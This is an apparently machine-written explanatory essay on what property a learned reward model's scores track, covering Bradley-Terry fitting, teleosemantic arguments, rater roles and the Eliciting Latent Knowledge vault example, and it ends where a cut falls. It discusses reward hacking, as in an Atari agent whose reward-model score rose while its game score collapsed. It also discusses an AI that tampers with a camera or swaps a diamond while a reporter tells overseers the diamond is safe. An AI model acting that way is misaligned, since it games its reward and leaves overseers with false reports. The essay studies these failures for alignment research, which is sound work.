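# Which property a learned reward model's ratings track

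## How a reward model is trained, and what it means to say which property it rates

A reward model is trained to score an AI system's output, given the request, with a single number. Developers then train the system to produce high-scoring outputs more often. Reward models are usually used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turns a language model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. People compare outputs, developers train the reward model to predict those comparisons, and its scores then replace human judgments for the rest of the training.

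Reward models are trained on human judgments because the goal is often hard to write as a formula. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) give the example of a household robot, and point out that engineered rewards often reward behaviour that usually accompanies success but has no value in itself. A learned reward model spares the designer from writing the formula, but leaves open what its score measures. A high score for an answer to a medical question might reflect that the answer is true. It might equally reflect that the answer looked true to a contractor with a few minutes to spend on it, or that the contractor liked its manner. The score may not track any single property.

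### From choices to scores

In an early and much-cited version of the method, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person watched two short video clips of an agent's behaviour and marked the better one. The researchers fitted a reward function to these marks, treating it as a hidden quantity that explains the person's choices. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the same idea to language models at OpenAI in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which describes the resulting system, InstructGPT, in enough detail to follow step by step.

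The team trained the reward model using about 33,000 prompts, most of them requests that customers had typed into OpenAI's test interface. Contractors, about forty in all, ranked four to nine outputs per prompt from best to worst. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected output. Such pairs are called comparison data, and the people who supply them are called raters. A rater can also be a language model, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes many such systems. The team then took a language model with 6 billion parameters, removed the layer that turns its internal state into a choice of next word, and trained it to output a number instead.

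The last stage used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The policy, the model that produces the outputs, answered a prompt, and the reward model scored the answer. The training algorithm then adjusted the policy to increase this score minus a penalty for moving far from its starting point.

The link between choices and numbers is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it as follows. Suppose every item has a hidden positive strength p, and that a judge picks item A over item B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). An item of strength 3 then beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Now write each strength as the exponential of a score r, which may be any number, positive or negative. The formula becomes

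P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability climbs towards 1 as A's score pulls ahead. To fit the scorer, developers adjust its parameters so as to lower the average, over all recorded pairs, of the loss

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

The loss on a pair of outputs is 0.693 when the reward model gives both the same score, close to zero when it scores the preferred output much higher, and large when it scores the preferred output much lower.

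The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores. As Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) note in *Helping or Herding?*, you can add a constant to every score for a given prompt, and a different constant for the next prompt, without changing the fit. So a score of 1.3 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues chose a zero point by shifting the scores so that the answers their contractors had written averaged zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reports that the Bradley-Terry form still dominates practice, and warns against reading a score as the probability that an answer is correct.

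The formula also doesn't define what makes one output better than another, so anything that ties a comparison-trained score to truth or approval has to come from something other than the mathematics of the fit. Lambert describes a developer who builds the pairs from mathematics problems, with a correct solution preferred and an incorrect one rejected. The result is still a Bradley-Terry reward model with the same loss, and only the source of the pairs has changed. He distinguishes it from an outcome reward model, which learns from a label of correct or incorrect on each separate solution and, unlike the Bradley-Terry model, outputs a probability of correctness.

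### Two scorers with the same record

Two hand-written scorers illustrate how much the data can leave undetermined. The truth scorer gives +1 to a true answer and −1 to a false one. The plausibility scorer gives +1 to an answer that looks true to a rater with ordinary knowledge and little time, and −1 to one that looks false to that rater.

Suppose every training pair resembles one in which the prompt asks for the capital of France and the two answers are Paris and Oslo. Paris is both true and plausible, Oslo is neither, and the rater picks Paris. The truth scorer and the plausibility scorer both give Paris +1 and Oslo −1. The difference is 2, so both predict the rater's choice with probability σ(2) = 0.881 and have a loss of −log 0.881 = 0.127. Any weighted average of the two scorers also gives +1 and −1, and so has the same loss. Adding a million more pairs of this kind would still leave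 all these losses equal.

Reno, Nevada, lies west of Los Angeles, although most people who picture the map will say east. The answers "west" and "east" therefore form a discordant pair, meaning that ranking them by truth gives the opposite order to ranking them by plausibility. The truth scorer gives "west" a probability of 0.881 of winning the comparison, and the plausibility scorer gives it 0.119.

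| Pair | Truth scorer | Plausibility scorer | Equal mix | Three parts truth, one part plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris over Oslo | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| West over east | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.731 |

The values +1 and −1 are arbitrary. If raters never disagreed about such pairs, the fit would push the scores further apart, and doubling them would cut the loss to 0.018. The loss would fall equally for both scorers, so they would remain tied however the scores were rescaled. A single pair that the two scorers ranked differently would break the tie. The comparison data also don't show how the raters reached their judgments, since a person who checked every answer in an atlas and a person who went by feel would have left identical records. Formal results on identifiability address whether unlimited comparison data of a richer kind would single out one reward function.

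### Four questions in one phrase

"Which property does the reward model rate?" can ask at least four things, and people who answer it differently are not always disagreeing.

The question of which property a reward model rates can be about what its designers intended it to rate. For InstructGPT, the documents make this fairly clear. Ouyang and colleagues wanted a model that acts on the user's intentions, including implicit ones such as staying truthful, and they adopted an existing standard of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

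In the same project, the researchers instructed the contractors producing the training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. They reversed the order for the final evaluations because truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about. The reward model therefore learned from judgments made under a standard that its designers did not use to assess the finished system. The raters were also not the users, so they had to guess from the text of a prompt what its writer had wanted. Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists tone, length, format, honesty, the rater's culture and the interface on the rater's screen among the things compressed into the single number. For some prompts, there is no truth to judge. Another chapter of Lambert's book contrasts a question about who is president, which has a right answer, with a request for a poem about an optimistic goldfish,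 which does not.

The question can also be about causes, meaning which feature of an output would change the score if someone altered only that feature. The designers' plans and the raters' instructions aren't enough to answer this. For example, Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT hedged too much. When asked what happens to a pumpkin if someone fires a cannonball straight at it, the model replied that nobody can accurately predict the outcome. They suspect that this came partly from their instructions to raters to reward epistemic humility. Raters may have favoured outputs that hedged, and the reward model may then have learned to score hedging highly. If so, the designers meant to reward humility, but the score responded to the wording that usually expresses it. They did not test this explanation by varying the hedging alone.

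A cleaner example involves no raters or training. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of language models answering legal questions, tracked two hand-written scores. One gave +1 for a correct answer, −1 for an incorrect one and 0 where it could extract no answer. The other used a weighted formula over surface features, including citations and length, to rate how lawyerly the text looked, regardless of correctness. Length had a weight of only 0.25, while the largest weight was 0.40. But because of how the terms were scaled, one more citation barely changed the score, which behaved almost entirely as a smooth function of length. The score's name misdescribes what drives it even though anyone can read the formula, whereas a fitted reward model has billions of parameters in place of the formula.

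Finally, the question can ask what the score represents, in the sense in which a fuel gauge represents the amount of fuel in a tank. The position of a float moves the needle, but most people would still say that the gauge represents the fuel, and that it is wrong about the fuel if the float sticks. So what a signal represents can differ from its immediate cause. Theories disagree about what determines this. Teleosemantics, a family of theories in philosophy, appeals to the function that the signal acquired through a history of selection or learning. Two people may agree about every intention, instruction and cause behind a reward model's scores and still disagree about whether it rates truth badly or plausibility well.

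### Underdetermination, indeterminacy and error

The two-scorer example is a case of underdetermination because the evidence fits several answers, although one of them may be correct. Machine-learning researchers call a closely related problem underspecification. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) defines it as the gap between the information in a dataset and the information a model needs to behave as desired. In the paper's main illustration, three models that answer questions about images gave identical answers on most of the training and validation data but relied on different parts of the images.

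Reward models, too, can be about equally accurate on familiar comparisons and still disagree about new outputs. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and size by fine-tuning five language models five times each. The language models differed only in the random seed of their initial training. On new comparisons from the same source as the training data, the standard deviation of the reward models' accuracy was below one percentage point on both tasks that used preference data. But when the reward models picked the best of sixteen new outputs, two that started from different language models chose different winners more than half the time. Some of those splits may be near-ties among similar texts, and mean accuracy on the preference tasks was only about 66 to 71 percent, which left room for disagreement even on familiar material. These explanations account less well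 for the gap in scores, since reward models that started from other language models rated the winners significantly lower than the reward model that had chosen them.

The language model that a reward model is built from can have a recognisable effect on its ratings. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. On the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom". The preference data cannot explain this difference, because it was the same for both models. The same split appeared across ten leading reward models, where Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher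 and Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher.

A particular reward model can still rate a definite property, even though the training data underdetermine which scorer results. Training produces one function, and anybody with access can run it on the Reno question to see how it rates the answers. Test sets help only if they include cases where the possible scorers would give different ratings. Most prompts in *RewardBench 2* (2025) come with four answers, one of them correct, so guessing succeeds on 25 percent of those prompts. A reward model that does well there ranks correct answers highly, but the plausibility scorer would do equally well if the wrong answers also look wrong to an ordinary rater.

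Indeterminacy is the stronger claim that no fact makes one account of what a model rates correct and the others incorrect, so no amount of evidence would settle the question. Suppose researchers have run a scorer on every possible answer and found that it behaves exactly like the mixture in the last column of the table, three parts truth to one part plausibility. The scorer might be rating truth imperfectly, or rating a blend of truth and plausibility perfectly. The researchers already have every score, so if anything settles which it is, it must be something else, perhaps the history of the training or the purpose of the people who did it. Anyone who thinks those also leave the matter open must conclude that the rated property is indeterminate, at least between these two candidates.

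Error is different again, because a score can only be wrong if the scorer rates some particular property. A high score for "east" is an error if the scorer rates truth, but correct if it rates plausibility.

A reward model's published error rate depends on whose judgments count as correct. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted their raters' choices 72.4 percent of the time, and 69.6 percent of the time for raters whose judgments were not used in training. The raters agreed with each other only 72.6 percent of the time, so much of the shortfall must come from disagreement among people, and calling it the model's error requires deciding which of them the model should have matched. Raters can also make mistakes. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* allowed for this in its fitting procedure by assuming a constant chance that the human picks the wrong clip, however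 large the difference between the two. That assumption is sensible for lapses of attention, but it does not correct for a falsehood that most raters would believe.

### The reward model and the policy

Developers train a reward model to predict raters' judgments, then use its scores to train a second model, the policy. No rater needs to look at the policy outputs being scored. Claims about what "the AI" has learned to value often confuse these two models, even though they are trained differently.

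Two scorers that tie on the training data can produce very different policies. In the idealised solution that Christian and colleagues set out, the trained policy multiplies each output's old probability by e^(βr), where r is the score and β sets how strongly the score changes the probabilities, then rescales them to sum to 1. Take β = 1 and a policy that was equally likely to say "west" or "east" about Reno. Training on the truth scorer makes it say "west" 88 percent of the time, while training on the plausibility scorer, which had the same loss on every recorded comparison, makes it say "east" 88 percent of the time.

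Selecting for high scores also favors behavior that the reward model overrates. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes an Atari experiment in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. During training, the agent's score from the reward model rose while its actual game score collapsed. Eisenstein and colleagues found a related pattern in text summarization, where reward models trained on the same comparisons agreed less and less about a policy's outputs as the policy was trained against one of them. The penalty for moving away from the starting policy slows this down but does not correct the reward model's errors.

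A chatbot that produces convincing falsehoods is weak evidence about which property its reward model rates. The reward model may rate plausibility, in which case the chatbot has learned to produce plausible text. Or the reward model may rate truth fairly well on the kind of output that raters compared, but training has led the chatbot to produce a different kind, on which the reward model no longer rates truth well. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to test the reward model directly on both kinds of output. What the chatbot aims at, if anything, is a separate question, because training can select a system for high scores without giving it any internal estimate of them.

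One view is that the instructions given to raters determine which property a reward model rates. If raters were asked to judge truthfulness, the model rates truthfulness, and a high score for a convincing falsehood is an error. A second view is that the model rates what it was fitted to, which is what raters believe or approve of, so the same score is accurate. A third is that the model rates no single property, because its score combines many considerations in proportions that nobody chose. Some designers try to avoid the dispute by defining a reward for a named property, such as factual accuracy, but they then have to show that the scores track that property.

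## The view that the instructions to raters fix the rated property

On this view, if a developer tells raters to judge truthfulness, the resulting reward model rates truthfulness. The reward model receives only the raters' choices, never the instructions, so anyone who holds this view has to explain how the instructions can determine what the scores are about. The most developed explanation draws on teleosemantics.

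### Information and function

On teleosemantic theories, a state represents something when it carries information about that thing and evolution or learning preserved the state for that reason.

Information alone doesn't allow for error. If a nerve cell fires at edges and also at some shadows, its firing correlates with edges-or-shadows, and by that standard it is never wrong. The cell's history of natural selection supplies a standard by which it can be wrong. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but their function is pumping, because pumping helped past animals with hearts survive. Similarly, certain cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges because natural selection favoured them for responding to edges, so such a cell misrepresents when it fires at a shadow.

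Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, apply this account to language models. They ask whether a system trained only on text can have internal states that are about anything outside text, regardless of how users interpret its output. The information condition is the easier one to meet. People write about the world they live in, so their writing carries information about it, and a model trained on that writing gets the information indirectly. Most people's thoughts about enriched uranium are connected to it in the same indirect way.

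It is harder to show that the states have the function of carrying this information. A language model's immediate task is to predict the next word, and a prediction can succeed or fail without anyone checking a fact. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore distinguish this proximate function from an ultimate function, which is what the model is supposed to achieve by predicting words. They cite earlier work by the philosopher Patrick Butlin on whether a model's history connects it to the right things in the world.

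Their main argument is that the policy's ultimate function comes from the instructions to raters. Developers tell raters to rank outputs by norms that usually include honesty or truthfulness. Whether an answer is truthful depends on the facts, so whether the policy earns reward depends partly on the facts too. Training strengthens whatever inside the policy helps it earn reward. The policy thereby acquires the function of producing true statements, and when it produces a false one, it fails at that function and misrepresents.

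### From the preprint to the published paper

In their 2023 preprint, Coelho Mollo and Millière attributed the function to the model as a whole. Their 2025 revision more precisely attributes it to particular internal states, whose function is to track the facts the model needs to answer truthfully. The revision also adds an idealised case in which judges rank answers only by how much truth and how little falsehood they contain. Training on these rankings preserves internal states because they help the model meet a standard of factual accuracy. A footnote limits the conclusion to subjects on which the training stressed accuracy.

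The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* appeared in *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* in February 2026. The preprint's abstract had singled out models trained with RLHF as the most likely to succeed, but the published abstract makes the claim about language models generally and states the two conditions, information and a history of selection. The preprint also said that some theories require only a history of learning, whereas the 2025 revision treats training itself as a form of selection. The emphasis on raters remained. In a Brains Blog post about the published paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière still call fine-tuning for norms such as factual accuracy their "most straightforward argument".

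The philosopher Grindrod objected in 2024 that fine-tuning is too marginal a procedure to determine whether a system's states are about the world, since language models were already impressive before it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressiveness is irrelevant, since many simple organisms have states that represent and a complex system might produce impressive output with none. The objection also has less force against a reward model. Fitting to comparisons is a small part of a chatbot's training, but it is the only part of a reward model's training that makes its output function as a score.

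### Why frequent error does not remove the function

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that accuracy and function are separate matters, so the fact that language models often state falsehoods doesn't show that they lack the function of stating truths. A model that sometimes makes things up can still have states that represent the world, provided that training selected those states for carrying information about it. They compare this to predator detection in animals. When missing a predator is fatal and a false alarm does little harm, an alarm that is usually wrong can be the best one to have.

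In an invented example, missing a predator is 100 times as harmful to an animal as fleeing needlessly, so the animal does better to flee whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 in 101. If one rustle in twenty is a predator, an alarm that goes off at every rustle is wrong 95 percent of the time. Its function is still to signal predators, since the alarm persists because of the one time in twenty that it is right.

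So a system can have the function of tracking truth and still err often, but this doesn't show that a given system has that function. In the predator case, it is clear which occasions kept the alarm in existence. But a state that helps to score answers was mostly useful on answers that were both true and plausible, like Paris as the capital of France, so those occasions don't show which property it was useful for tracking. Philosophers have long argued over a similar case, a frog that snaps at flies and at other small dark moving things. Coelho Mollo and Millière set such worries aside, saying they are misguided once we treat theories of representation as scientific explanations.

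That may be fair enough for their own question, which is whether a model's states concern the world at all. It helps less with reward models, because whether hurried contractors find an answer convincing is also a fact about the world, and is as much outside the text as whether the answer is true. The argument could therefore fully establish that the states concern the world and still leave open whether they track truth or plausibility.

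### From the policy to the reward model

The argument concerns the policy and describes the reward model only briefly, as a component that predicts how people would evaluate a response. But under RLHF the policy gets its rewards from the reward model, which does not check facts. The 2023 preprint's claim that the policy is rewarded for matching reality is true only to the extent that the reward model's scores track reality, so for a policy trained this way the argument has to account for the reward model. The idealised case of 2025 avoids this problem by using direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

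The distinction between proximate and ultimate functions offers one way to extend the argument. Predicting rankings would be the reward model's proximate function, and tracking truth would be the ultimate function this serves. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a precedent in Othello-GPT, a small model trained only to predict moves in transcripts of Othello games. It developed internal states that encode which squares each player holds. When researchers altered one of these states so that a piece changed sides, the model's predictions changed to suit the altered board. Tracking the board helped the model predict moves, so on the teleosemantic account this became the function of those states. Similarly, if raters mostly prefer true answers, a state that tracks truth will help a reward model predict their preferences.

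The analogy has two weaknesses. First, the rules of Othello strictly determine which moves can appear in a transcript, while truth constrains raters' choices only as far as the raters can recognise it. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves expect the Othello result to carry over only to limited domains. Second, Othello-GPT's output is a prediction of the next move, however well its internal states represent the board. A reward model could likewise have an internal state that represents whether an answer is true, while its score remained a prediction of what raters will prefer.

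The function might instead come from the designers. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that many design choices shape AI systems, as they do other artefacts. When developers train several reward models and keep one, they select for predicting raters if they keep the model that best predicts raters' new choices, and for truth if they keep the one that does best on independently checked answers. On this version, the instructions are only part of the relevant history. A developer who told raters to judge truthfulness but then tested only for agreement with raters would have selected for two different things.

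The view is most plausible when the training data doesn't depend on raters' opinions. In Lambert's example of pairs built from mathematics problems, the preferred solution in each pair is the correct one. When people do the rating, critics can object that training selects for whatever matches the raters' beliefs.

### Identical models with different instructions

Two teams could train reward models on the same pairs of answers, such as Paris and Oslo. One team tells its raters to choose the true answer, and the other to choose the answer that most people would believe. Both groups of raters choose Paris and agree on every other pair. If the teams also start from the same language model and use the same random seed, their reward models will be identical in every parameter. On the view that instructions fix the rated property, the first model nevertheless rates truth and the second rates plausibility.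 If both give a high score to the false but plausible answer that Reno lies east of Los Angeles, the view implies that only the first model has made an error.

Teleosemanticists already accept verdicts of this kind, odd as they sound. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a language model that has only been pre-trained but by coincidence has exactly the same parameters as a fully trained chatbot. They conclude that training on human preferences makes certain states of the chatbot represent the world, and that the same states in the duplicate do not. In their view, a third model, whose random starting parameters happen to match the chatbot's, represents nothing until it has a learning history.

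The drawback of this view concerns explanation. On the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a good theory of representation for neural networks should, among other things, help predict what happens when researchers intervene on a state. The two reward models respond identically to every intervention, so the difference in what they supposedly rate doesn't help predict their scores. The difference does matter for deciding what to repair, since the team that asked for truth has a reason to correct the score for "east" and the other team has a reason to leave it alone.

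The appeal to history also helps sort the causes of a score. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on Gemma and Llama favoured different words even when trained on the same preference data. A teleosemanticist can treat that difference as a by-product, like the noise of the heart, which affects the scores but is not part of what they rate, because the comparisons did not select for it.

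A defender could drop teleosemantics. Coelho Mollo and Millière seek a kind of meaning that does not depend on interpreters, but a fuel gauge does not need that kind. Its makers built it to show fuel, and drivers use it that way. A score might rate truthfulness in the same sense, because its makers and users treat it as a measure of truthfulness. But this standard is too easy to meet. If treating a score as a measure were enough, the length-driven formula in *Better Call Reward* would rate lawyerliness, though badly, and so would a random number generator with the same label.

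### Instructions that name several criteria

The idealised judges described in 2025 rank answers by truth alone, but real instructions to raters usually include several criteria, most often helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that each of the three depends on the world, since advice helps only if it works and an output is harmful because of its consequences. That is enough for their purpose, but it doesn't establish which of the three a score tracks.

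Suppose a user asks for a day trip by train. One answer gives only the departure times, all correct. The other gives a full itinerary, with walks and a place for lunch, but gets one departure time wrong. Raters who judge only truthfulness will prefer the first answer. Raters told to put helpfulness first may well prefer the itinerary, and a reward model that learns from them will score it higher. Under that instruction the high score is correct, even though the itinerary contains a false statement.

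The policy is different because its output can fulfil one function and fail at another. The itinerary, for example, is helpful but false. A reward model gives an output a single number, which doesn't record each success and failure separately.

InstructGPT illustrates the difficulty, because its raters put helpfulness first during training but not in the final evaluations. If the instructions fix the rated property, it must be the training instructions that do so, since only they shaped the reward model's scores. On this view, the reward model rated a combination of criteria in which helpfulness came first, whatever its designers cared about most. A defender can accept this and say that the score rates overall compliance with the instructions, but instructions that rank one criterion above another seldom say how large a gain in helpfulness outweighs a small falsehood, so the raters have to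 decide that themselves. Some developers avoid the problem by training a separate scorer for each criterion.

### Three roles for a rater

An instruction with one criterion can still be ambiguous, because it may not specify whose standard the rater should apply. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they may have authority, so that their verdict counts because of who they are, for instance a representative sample of the public. Coyne addresses how developers should recruit and instruct raters, not what a score represents. But if instructions fix the rated property, instructing raters to take a different role changes that property.

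Suppose raters are asked "Is this output harmful?" about a chatbot's guide to a five-day water fast. Suppose also that the designers consider such guides acceptable, the medical danger is serious, three in ten people in the community think the guide is harmful, and a representative panel narrowly votes to class it as harmful.

| Role of the raters | Rated property | Correct rating of the guide |
|---|---|---|
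| Extending the designers' judgment | Harmfulness as the designers judge it | Not harmful |
| Evidence about a fact | Actual harmfulness | Harmful |
| Evidence about community belief | How widely the community considers the output harmful | Three in ten say harmful |
| Authority | Harmfulness as the panel decides it | Harmful |

The two ratings of "harmful" can be wrong for different reasons. New medical evidence could overturn the factual rating. It could also give the panel a reason to vote again, but it would not show that the panel had misreported anything, because the vote settles the matter. Coyne adds that the panel's verdict must still be a reasonable view of harmfulness and not of something else.

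The wording of an instruction can indicate which role the raters have. Coyne's examples include "Which best fits company policy?", which points to the designers' judgment, and "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?", which points to community belief. Asking raters whether the system should be able to produce an output at all invites them to exercise authority. An instruction that only asks them to evaluate whether an output is offensive fits every role.

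How a developer handles disagreement is another sign of whether raters are extending the designers' judgment or supplying evidence about community belief. In the first case, a dissenting vote is noise, and taking the majority's answer is usually harmless. In the second, the split is what the developer needs to measure. If 30 percent of raters prefer one output to another, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the separate votes gives a score difference of about −0.85, since σ(−0.85) ≈ 0.3. If the developer records only the majority's choice, the pair looks unanimous, and the fit pushes the scores further apart.

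### What role real raters had

By this test, on a strict reading, the truthfulness instruction for InstructGPT asked raters to report what the researchers would have judged truthful, rather than simply what was true, and the reward model rated that. Coyne classes the project as a case of extension because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. The researchers also screened candidate raters for agreement with their own judgments, with a soft cut-off at 75 percent.

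Coyne allows an exception for cases where the designers themselves want to track an independent standard, such as truth. If they want raters to find out what is true, and not merely to agree with them, then extending the designers' judgment and supplying evidence about the facts are the same task. On that reading, the right raters are good at telling true from false, and a developer should not screen them for agreement with the designers for its own sake. InstructGPT's screening for agreement with researchers fits this reading poorly, although agreement on easy factual questions could also serve as a rough test of competence.

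Coyne calls a mixture of authority and extension flatly inconsistent, because raters cannot have independent authority over a system if its designers remove them for disagreeing. But evidence and authority can coexist, as they do in a jury. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because of how their members were chosen.

Many instructions don't specify which standard raters should apply. InstructGPT's raters were to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne argues that a rater would not know whether to interpret these words according to company policy, personal understanding or community standards. Different raters would then apply different standards, and the training data would mix several properties under one name. Coyne suggests that this partly explains why raters so often disagree, which is plausible but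 untested. The disagreement among InstructGPT's raters could also come from near-ties between outputs or from ordinary differences of taste. A direct test would give matched groups of raters the same outputs, with instructions that differed only in the role they assigned, and compare the rankings.

Coyne recommends choosing the raters' role to suit the question. For the accuracy of a medication dose, raters should supply evidence about a fact, and developers should recruit people who know about medicine. For offensiveness, raters should supply evidence about community standards. Who won the 2020 United States election also has a factual answer, but Coyne treats whether a chatbot should give it as a matter for authority, because the decision to refuse raises questions of democratic legitimacy. A reward model's high score for a refusal on such a prompt would not be a mistake about who won.

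The roles apply even when the rater is a language model. In constitutional AI, developers write a set of principles and a language model judges which outputs comply. Coyne treats the choice of principles as an extension of the designers' judgment. But the model draws on its training text when it applies a word such as "harmful" to a particular output, and that text may reflect community standards, independent moral thinking or both. So part of the standard behind the scores comes from text that nobody wrote as an instruction to a rater.

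## The view that ratings report what raters believe or approve

Suppose a developer tells a rater to pick the true answer, and the rater mistakenly picks "east" when asked whether Reno is east or west of Los Angeles. The choice is recorded as a win for "east", just as it would be if Reno were east of Los Angeles, and training raises the reward model's score for that answer. On the belief view, the model's ratings track what its raters believe, or more broadly what they approve of, so its high score for "east" is accurate, whatever the developer told the rater to do.

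### The argument from selection

The belief view starts from the fact that a reward model is fitted only to the raters' choices. If the facts about Reno were different but everyone's beliefs stayed the same, the raters would make the same choices and the fit would produce the same scores. A change in beliefs would change the scores even if the facts stayed the same. Facts can also affect the scores through the text that the underlying language model learned from, but people wrote that text and their beliefs shaped it too. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) describes fine-tuning as making a model more likely to produce outputs "labelled as true", and the belief view depends on the fact that an output can be labelled as true without being true.

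Fitting a reward model to raters' choices penalises it for being right where the raters were wrong. Suppose raters see 1,000 pairs, each with one true and one false answer, and try to pick the true one, but pick the false one 50 times because they believe it. A scorer that tracks truth gives every true answer one score and every false answer a lower one. Its average loss is lowest, at 0.199, when the gap between the two scores predicts that the true answer wins with probability 0.95. A scorer that ranks answers by what the raters believe predicts all 1,000 choices, so widening the gap between its scores brings its loss arbitrarily close to zero. A policy trained on that second scorer has a similar incentive, since a convincing falsehood earns the same reward as an equally convincing truth. Experiments with misled raters are needed to measure how often real raters accept such falsehoods.

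This argument doesn't imply that a reward model's ratings also track raters' accidental clicks. These clicks are random, so learning them can't help the model predict new choices. Misconceptions that raters share, however, follow a pattern, and learning that pattern improves the model's predictions.

Strictly, the argument concerns approval, because the reward model is fitted to raters' choices and not to their reasons. A rater who believes both answers may pick the friendlier one. The narrower claim, that scores reflect what raters believe, holds only where raters choose based on what they think is true.

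### A connection to the world through the raters

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reaches a similar conclusion from within teleosemantics. It argues that language models have more trouble than people have noticed in meeting the requirement of a suitable selection history. On this account, a model's internal states represent which words occur together before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning redirects them toward the human beliefs expressed in text and in annotations of outputs. The conclusion is about language models in general, but it extends easily to reward models, which developers also fine-tune on annotations. The paper also argues that a system can have some competence about the world, at least in the case of understanding, without states directed at the world. If so, a reward model that represented only beliefs could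 still be good at picking out true answers wherever its raters were well informed.

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, explains why a history of selection might connect a model only to raters' beliefs. (The journal issue is dated 2023, although the paper answers Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2025 revision.) A frog whose detector fires at shadows goes hungry, so whether a detector persists depends on actual flies. In RLHF, a rater judges an output against her own beliefs, and the model receives her judgment as a number. Cojocariu grants that this is real selection, but says that it selects for text that satisfies the rater. The frog that represents the flies is also the animal that eats or starves, whereas the model depends on the rater for its connection to the world.

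*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) points out that people can alter the training text and feedback however they like, so nothing guarantees in principle that a language model will go on representing the world. Ruyant argues in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that language models represent a class of appropriate text that their makers construct. Appropriateness is closer to approval than to belief, since a text can be appropriate for many reasons besides seeming true.

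Cojocariu's main illustration is a group of settlers on Mars who bring a language model trained on Earth. For them "outside" soon means a lethal vacuum, but the model will keep suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until developers train it on text the settlers have written. A reward model fitted to raters on Earth would likewise keep scoring that suggestion highly. This example supports the view less than it seems to. A frog's detector would also keep firing if someone moved the frog to a pond where the only small dark moving things were drifting seeds, and a teleosemanticist would still say that the detector's function was to detect flies. A better test would separate belief from fact during training. If the settlers all held the same false belief about Mars and developers used them as raters, the new reward model would learn to score the falsehood highly.

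Coelho Mollo and Millière liken such a connection to what people learn from testimony, but they concede on the Brains Blog that a language model's complete dependence on human mediation is a substantial difference from the biological case. The difference matters here because a reward model being fitted to a fixed set of choices cannot check them against the world, as a person who doubts some testimony sometimes can.

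### The diamond and the camera

Researchers in AI safety have arrived at the same two candidates, truth and human belief, without using a theory of representation. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and another model, in effect a reward model, learns to predict their judgments. The system then searches for actions that the reward model scores highly. The reward model gives a high score to any sequence of actions that leaves what looks like a diamond on camera, including sequences that swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera.

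The predictor must take such tampering into account to predict that the camera will still show a diamond afterward. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. Developers train the reporter on simple scenes in which people can tell what happened, hoping it will also give true answers about scenes people cannot follow.

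Two different reporters could achieve the same loss in this training. The direct translator translates the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person who saw the predicted video and the actions would believe. Both give the same answers as long as people judge the simple scenes correctly. When the tampering is too clever for people to detect, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

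If people mislabel even a few of the simple scenes, the human simulator reproduces their mistakes and so has the lower loss. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside because they think the problem is hard enough without them. But the mistakes matter a great deal to the belief view, because without them training rewards both reporters equally, and anyone who claims that the reporter's function is to match human belief needs another reason. Christiano and colleagues suggest one when they remark that the human simulator is in some sense the correct way to produce the labels, since people produced them by judging videos.

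### Attempts to favour the direct translator

Christiano and colleagues consider a series of possible remedies and reject any for which they can describe a plausible case where it would still produce a bad reporter. This standard is deliberately severe. The counterexamples are hypothetical, not experimental results, and some of the remedies might work well in practice.

The first remedies improve the labels. A person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then record what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find, and the operator exploits one that an observer doesn't check for. The observer will see nothing wrong, so a reporter that simulates this observer will disagree with the operator's label. But a reporter could simulate an observer who checks for all hundred. It would match every label in training and still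 miss an attack that relied on a fact about transistors that no human knew.

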